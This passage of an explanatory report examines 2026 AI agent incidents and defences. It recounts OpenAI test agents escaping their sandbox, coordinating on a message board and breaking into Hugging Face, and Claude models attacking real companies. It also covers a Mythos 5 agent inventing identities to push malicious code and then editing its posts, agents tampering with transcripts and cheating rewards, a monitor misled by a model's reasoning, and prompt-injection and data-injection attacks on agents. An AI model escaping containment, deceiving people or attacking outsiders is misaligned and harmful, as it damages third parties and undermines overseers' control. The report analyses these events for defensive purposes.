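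Company filings from both before and after the incident were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, a category that probably includes deleted databases, and for 2 per cent of harms to society at large. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. The matched set excludes companies that aren't registered with the regulator.

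Allmendinger and colleagues also had language models identify who provided each system and who deployed it. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, two models scored between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers but between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. The deployer can be hard to identify when several companies contribute parts. The study uses the EU's definition, under which a person who uses AI privately isn't a deployer, so the developer who lost a personal website to Opus 5 probably wouldn't count as one.

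About two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor groups news reports about the same event, and mistakes in early reports can remain in its entries. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The entry also gives a 30-hour outage, a figure that seems to come from Crane's complaint that Railway had no answer about recovery after 30 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page is more careful and describes the deletion as reported.

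Blame is harder to record than dates because it depends on whose account is used. Crane faults Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's tokens were confusing, but also faults how the agent interpreted its task and recommends Railway's own tools for agents. Grigorev blames himself. Coding the causes from the victims' accounts would therefore attribute the PocketOS incident to its suppliers and the DataTalks.Club incident to its user. Yet in both cases the agent had far too much access, the model made a wrong guess, and nothing delayed the deletion.

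Differences in companies' willingness to publish also distort the counts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents described in enough detail, excluding tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Of the 24 incidents it found, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic also publishes more about its agents, so they may not misbehave more than other companies' agents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

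## Incidents inside AI laboratories and test institutes in 2026

In 2026, AI companies failed to notice severe incidents during tests of their own models, in some cases for months. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems while the companies or their partners were testing the models' hacking ability. In a similar exercise at AISI, agents targeted real people and organisations.

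In the PocketOS case, the model, the harness and the database came from three different companies, and none of them could see the whole arrangement. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could see the whole arrangement because it had trained the model that led the break-in and also ran the harness, the sandbox and the servers around it.

Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret string of characters, the flag. Testers usually switch off the safeguard classifiers to find out the most a model can do. The main barriers left between the agent and other people's computers are then the sandbox and whatever the model learned in training about where to stop.

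### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, which they shared and reached with the same credentials. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task tried to get out through this server, failed, and left a file there by accident. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking other agents to upload a protein data file it was missing. On 13 May, others began finding such notes and writing their own, which started the message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

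OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that date. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the improvised message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

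Two days later, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (the server processes that handle datasets) and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

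Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference that staff hadn't realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which were by then attacking its internal systems. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked them to the break-in. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

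OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents in May, in June and on 5 July. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, even though some of their colleagues had seen it. Those means were of little use while the people who had the evidence were in a different part of the company from those who could act on it.

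OpenAI's training also contributed to the break-in. It had trained the research model behind most of the activity to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing inputs against it. The agent found a way to reach the library itself, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the model's training runs. In one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

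OpenAI used AI systems to search old records for behaviour it already knew about, so these findings can't show that the training caused the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also played a smaller role in the break-in. But the rewards OpenAI designed did push the weights towards behaviour it didn't want.

### An attack the agents didn't need

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. Many held back from using it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of the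 1,200 agents on the board eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never switched on that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

Even a developer that knew exactly how it scored the test couldn't have predicted this behaviour from the scoring, because the agents were responding to a rule they had inferred from a document. In the three formulas, the false rule was part of the context c, but the environment contained no such rule.

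The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained short passages in which an agent had made one command look like another. The outside investigators relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to read the material. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Still, an agent that expects somebody to read its transcript has a reason to tamper with it, which matters to any developer that plans to catch misbehaviour by reading records afterwards.

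### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six of 141,006 runs. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach.

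That search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found nothing else as serious, so the total is four incidents in seven runs, each involving a single agent.

The four models got into trouble in different ways:

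- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness had disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times over the course of the run. In between, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. In four separate runs it attacked the real company's website, and in the worst of them it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
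- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install code, in the hope that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that firm's database.
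- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine, decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In July, Anthropic judged these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". After all, the three models that Anthropic then knew about had been told in their prompts that there was no internet, and Mythos 5 and the research model kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also concedes that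 it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

One experiment provides good evidence of bias. Anthropic took the tool results from the Mythos 5 run and showed them one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read only 1 per cent that way. The weights were identical, so the long context must account for the difference.

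Anthropic is investigating itself, and it used language models to grade much of the evidence. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, that gives METR access to transcripts and staff.

### Real targets and forbidden targets

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic reran them from particular points in the transcripts with changed evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent.

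Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

When the researchers inserted a message restating which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the message was the last thing in its context, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns followed. The experiments on goal drift described earlier used contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, but here just three turns made an explicit instruction less effective.

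Opus 4.7 behaved differently, because it already accepted that its target was a real company. Asked directly, it answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time, and that it had authorisation to be there 75 per cent of the time. It reasoned that the organisers must have arranged things with the company, since the site was reachable from the exercise. Anthropic tested four versions of the situation:

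| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, whereas a notice about permission cut the total from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of what remained was reading. This is evidence against Li and Zhao's claim that safe action can't be installed in weights, because the weights of Opus 4.7 did make it respond to authority once the context contained the relevant fact. But the model rarely looked for that fact itself, questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When Anthropic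 asked who had granted the authorisation, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

An office agent could make the same mistake with account C. If it assumes that the company wants to pay every invoice in the accounts mailbox, further proof that the invoice is real won't help. It needs to ask who approved the payee.

### Why one model stopped

Anthropic's July report took some comfort from the research model, which was the newest of the three it then knew about and the only one that stopped on recognising a real company. The reruns made this look more like luck. Starting from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within the next ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further block of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within m blocks would be

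1 − (1 − 0.055)ᵐ

which reaches about one half after 120 actions. The model might then have stopped fairly soon anyway. But if a model that has talked itself past one warning also talks itself past the next, the blocks aren't independent and it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Evidence that the company was real affected the model's behavior. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off. Inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the situation was real made it back off every time.

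The harness could also have made stopping much more likely. When Anthropic added instructions that let the research model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, the model did so in every rerun within four turns of finding its target dead. When the option was offered later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. A working "give up" command, which requires no change to the weights, would probably have prevented at least that incident.

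### Newer weights and a decision about training

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. The cheaper Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12 per cent.

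The absolute rates are probably too high, because an AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. The exercise doesn't show whether a model that behaves this way in a simulation would be harmless in reality or would make the mistake that Mythos 5 made.

Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out a few training tasks it had prepared. The tasks were impossible by design, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic trained versions with and without these tasks. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, partly because its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. Anthropic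 released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

A later experiment supports this judgement. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic's control over θ was therefore fairly strong. It used that control to make a product people liked, but its tests were too coarse to detect the resulting bias.

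Faulty training tasks may also have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a month-long freeze in the spring, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. To test the effects of such faults, its researchers trained a Claude Opus model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked.

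This fits OpenAI's account of its research model. It doesn't fully explain Mythos 5, because Anthropic found milder biased reasoning throughout that model's training but no increase over time. Anthropic hasn't identified a single root cause.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models in late July 2026. AISI ran the environment and the harness but had trained none of the models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers, as it usually did in such tests.

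In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test. In the worst sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

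AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

All seven models had internet access, but their behaviour varied widely. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
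|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The comparison makes Mythos 5 look a little worse against its rivals than it should, because Mythos 5's runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The result still agrees with Anthropic's simulated exercise, where Mythos 5 was also far worse than the other Claude models.

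AISI's set-up also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise within the rules but still acted outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction.

### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

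On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In a statement quoted by CTV News, Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cause was the same problem in its test environment that had affected other companies. Meta has given far less detail than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is unclear how its model interpreted the evidence that its target was real.

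In September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of these accidents on a blog, quotes a news report that the break-ins took place in May during a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the break-ins since July and hadn't considered them worth disclosing. OpenAI also had an incident in an Irregular test, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website.

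All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the evaluation supply chain, not in four independent model failures. The Irregular cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI support that conclusion as an account of how the agents got onto the internet. It says less about what they did once they were there, and a simple product separates the two:

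P(attack on an outsider) = P(reaches outside systems) × P(attacks, given that it has reached them)

In Irregular's tests, a configuration error largely determined the first factor, and fixing the error would have reduced that factor nearly to zero for every model. AISI deliberately set the first factor to one. The second factor varied with the weights, from 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 to none for five other models. It also varied with the context and the harness, as the permission notice and the exit command showed.

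The two factors are harder to separate in OpenAI's case because the weights affected both. Its agents had no open connection until they made one by finding flaws in the package server that the server's maker didn't know about. A more capable or more persistent model is more likely both to reach outside systems and to attack them, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's.

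What earlier agents leave behind can also raise the first factor. On 19 July, an agent running a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material from the earlier attack in the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the model would not have removed that material.

### The objection that the safeguards were off

One objection is that nobody uses AI the way these tests did. IBM quotes its engineer Bri Kopecki as saying, "This is just AI not having the right groundwork and rules set into place." IBM points out that the testers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards. Some of the tasks were also impossible. The OpenAI model that behaved worst was a prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their production safeguards would have blocked or flagged most of the acts. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction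 with the ChatGPT harness, if it holds up, also supports the objection.

The objection is strong against using these incidents to estimate a rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004 per cent, but most of those runs presumably had no working internet connection, so the figure is weak evidence of what a connected agent would do. AISI's 8 per cent comes from connected agents, but on exercises that invited attacks. Neither figure can be used to predict how often an office agent will break into a supplier's systems.

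It is weaker as a reason to set the incidents aside. Anthropic had removed the classifiers around its models but left their safety training in place. Customers could also use Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic accepts that Claude should behave properly when the other layers fail. The incidents tested this, and the safety training did not make the models behave properly.

Some of the incidents began without a request to hack anything. The first agents to attack OpenAI's package server or leave notes on it were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file. Willison describes another case, which became public in September, where OpenAI agents doing web research exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis.

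Anthropic also tested its models on ordinary software and data engineering tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 per cent of runs. Anthropic calls it the model most likely to do so, although its own chart shows a higher rate, 70 per cent, for the older Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 tried in 15 per cent of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

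## Limits set outside the model: permissions, checks and recovery

An agent's attempt to leave a sandbox does no harm if the sandbox blocks it, and a wrong payment does little harm if the bank rejects it or the company gets its money back. A deployer can set most limits of this kind without access to the weights.

### Smaller permissions

Suppose that one of the office agent's payments in 10,000 is wrong, and that a wrong payment takes everything the agent can reach. The average loss per payment is

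p × L

where p is the chance that a payment is wrong and L is the most it can take. If the agent's login covers an account holding €2,000,000, the average loss is €200 per payment. If the bank refuses transfers above €500, it is €0.05. A developer that wanted the same reduction from training would have to lower the error rate to one in 40 million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it had succeeded, testers would need about 120 million payments without a single error.

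The cap also blocks the €1,840 payment the company owes the printing firm, so an employee has to make it by hand. Because the cap applies to each transfer separately, a hijacked agent could send €500 to account C a hundred times unless the bank also limits the daily total.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, the tool it may use at a given step, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority a sub-agent inherits. The company can set the tool list in its harness, but only the bank can limit the login itself, and that limit holds even if the harness fails. A login that works only on a test database gives similar protection. Replit separated its test and live databases for this reason after its agent deleted live data.

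Limits derived from the user's request have held up well against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. Five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacker got past four of these, raising the attack success rate against one, a classifier, from zero to 28 per cent. It did not get past the fifth, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the request.

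Crude limits can stop an agent from completing most of its tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) ran a set of banking tasks with a filter that removes tools from the agent. The filter cut attack success from 4.3 per cent to zero, but the agent then completed only 25.0 per cent of its tasks, down from 86.6 per cent. The paper's own defence let through 0.5 per cent of attacks and kept task completion at 79.7 per cent.

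Permissions also don't distinguish well between two actions of the same type. In 78 per cent of the cases that the permission rules in *Bounded Agents* (2026) failed to stop, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, a payment to account C is the same type of action as the payment the employee asked for. Stopping it requires a rule about recipients, and somebody has to keep the list of recipients up to date.

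Many companies haven't narrowed their agents' access, but 94 per cent of respondents to a survey reported by Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, were confident that their agents didn't have too much access. In another survey, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, the incident rate was 76 per cent for organisations with over-privileged AI and 17 per cent for those with least-privilege controls. Both surveys came from security vendors, and organisations that restrict access are probably careful in other ways too, so restrictions alone may not explain the difference in incident rates.

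### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A deployer can also stop an attacker's text from influencing which actions the agent takes. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does this by splitting the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the invoice as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program: search the mailbox for the invoice, extract the amount due, pay that amount to account B.
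2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
4. The interpreter labels the amount with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

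The line about account C reaches only the second model, which can't call a tool or change the program. The money therefore goes to B whatever the email contains. The attacker can still try to make the second model return €4,840 instead of €1,840, and a policy has to block that, for example by rejecting large payments when the amount comes from an email.

The protection depends on how much the employee specified. If the employee asked to pay "the account on the invoice", the recipient also comes from the email. A policy can block the payment or let the email determine the recipient, but it can't identify the correct account.

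Whoever writes the harness can install CaMeL around an existing model, but CaMeL reduces what the agent can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this reduction for five models on a set of multi-step professional tasks. With CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

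The planning model has to write its program before any results come back, so the form of those results must be predictable. This is easy when the task doesn't depend on what the agent reads. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a small model with CaMeL-style separation summarised web pages successfully in nine of ten runs, and no attack worked. A request such as "do what the client asks in her email" is much harder, because the planning model can't read the email.

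False information is another weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. A strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects which branches the program takes, stopped them all. However, the paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments.

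Several designs from 2026 extend CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their example, which used three agents all running CaMeL, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for a database's records on job applicants, summarised them, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents handled as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and so also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

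The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The table shows attack success rates for four of the models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

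On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. The attacks in the table were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero attack success rate against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because the planning model can't look at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write plans with alternative branches for everything the agent might meet. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for simpler office tasks. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. Attackers could still push an agent into the wrong branch, for instance with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and led to a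 malicious site.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, checks the whole program before any tool runs. A company could require the director's approval before any payment above €1,000. If a path through the program reaches such a payment without that approval, the checker returns the path and the planning model tries again. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached the payment, after the earlier steps had taken effect. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

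### Checks on each action

Even with permissions and separation, an agent can still take some actions it shouldn't. A check examines each proposed action just before the harness carries it out.

The simplest checks are fixed rules, such as a ban on the command that deletes files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found many ways around such rules. In 77 reports, rules covered the harness's own file tools but not the command line, so an agent that couldn't open a file with those tools could still print it with a command. In another 52, a filter checked the text of a command instead of its effect. For example, blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting the file with a line of Python.

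Fixed rules should work better for payments than for files, because money can leave an account only through the bank, while there are many ways to delete a file. Sandboxes also contributed to problems in 41 reports, often by blocking legitimate work until the user switched them off.

Another option is to ask a person for approval. Claude Code used to do this by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. They weren't necessarily careless, since most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

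The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. But other evidence is consistent with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. The agents' submissions hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Some of the reviewers' growing trust may have been justified, but they also seem to have been checking the code less closely.

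People do better when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. The risk may also not be visible in a request. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program, which can run a malicious component that reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of each step. For the office agent, the company could ask an employee to confirm each new payee and let payments to known suppliers go through without confirmation.

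The third kind of check is a safeguard classifier. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers, and this rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them before improvements and 7 per cent afterwards.

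Earlier figures were less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* notes that Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17 per cent for an early version of auto mode. The paper tested that version on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits weren't, and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier didn't check edits to files. Classifiers also block some safe actions. When auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the doubtful cases then depend on user approval, which is the weaker check.

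### What the safeguards would have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested whether their safeguards would have stopped the 2026 break-ins. For three of its four incidents, Anthropic tested two product safeguards and one internal monitor, which checks transcripts after the event.

| Incident | Hacking classifiers | Auto mode | Internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have missed it; flagged about 1% of actions |
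| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model breaks into a stranger's system | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked 7% of actions | Would have caught it, because the model wrote about the harm |

The hacking classifiers did best, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped the test before the model did anything wrong. When Anthropic scored the actions without the instructions, each classifier still flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every incident. However, a hacking classifier is unlikely to flag a payment to account C.

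Auto mode probably let the research model continue because its instructions tell it not to block the intended parts of a hacking exercise. The internal monitor missed the most serious incident because it treated as true Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 to about 50 per cent.

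OpenAI reported less about what its checks miss. It gives results for auto-review and says the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the high-risk output in these tests. It also says the monitoring it has introduced since the break-in would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI's staff did receive an alert on 27 June, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

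Both companies tested their own safeguards on incidents they already understood. Most of these tests also used fixed records, whereas a real agent would have reacted to being blocked.

### Recovery

If every check fails, the company can still try to undo the damage. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 per cent of cases with a known outcome were easy to repair, 29 per cent took substantial effort, and 40 per cent involved some permanent loss, though people may be more likely to report the bad cases. In 68 per cent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so it was no help with the repair.

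Backups can restore data that an agent deletes, but they offer no protection if the agent's login can delete them too, as happened with the automatic snapshots at DataTalks.Club. They may also fail if nobody has tested them, and they don't include changes made since the last copy.

It is safer to hold an agent's changes back until somebody accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps the changes in a staging area and lets the agent inspect and reverse them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful change looked to the agent like part of the job, but it stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as before, and needed less input from users.

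Payments can work in a similar way if the bank holds the first transfer to any new account for a day. The printing firm gets its money a day late, but the company has time to notice that account C isn't the firm's. The delay helps only if somebody checks the transfer during that day. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 per cent of the file reports that record when they noticed, but people who never notice harm rarely write reports.

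Some effects can't be delayed or reversed. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make outsiders forget payment records they have seen. For actions with such effects, it has to rely on permissions and checks.

Shutdown limits further damage, but OpenAI took days to complete it after detecting its agents on 19 July. The company had shut down all known work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, including a way to end them if the staff on call don't respond.

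### When agents attack the barriers

All these limits are software or depend on it, and software has flaws, as OpenAI found with its package server. On 9 July, two OpenAI agents, acting separately, also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. As models get better at hacking, a deployer can't assume that a barrier that worked last year will still work.

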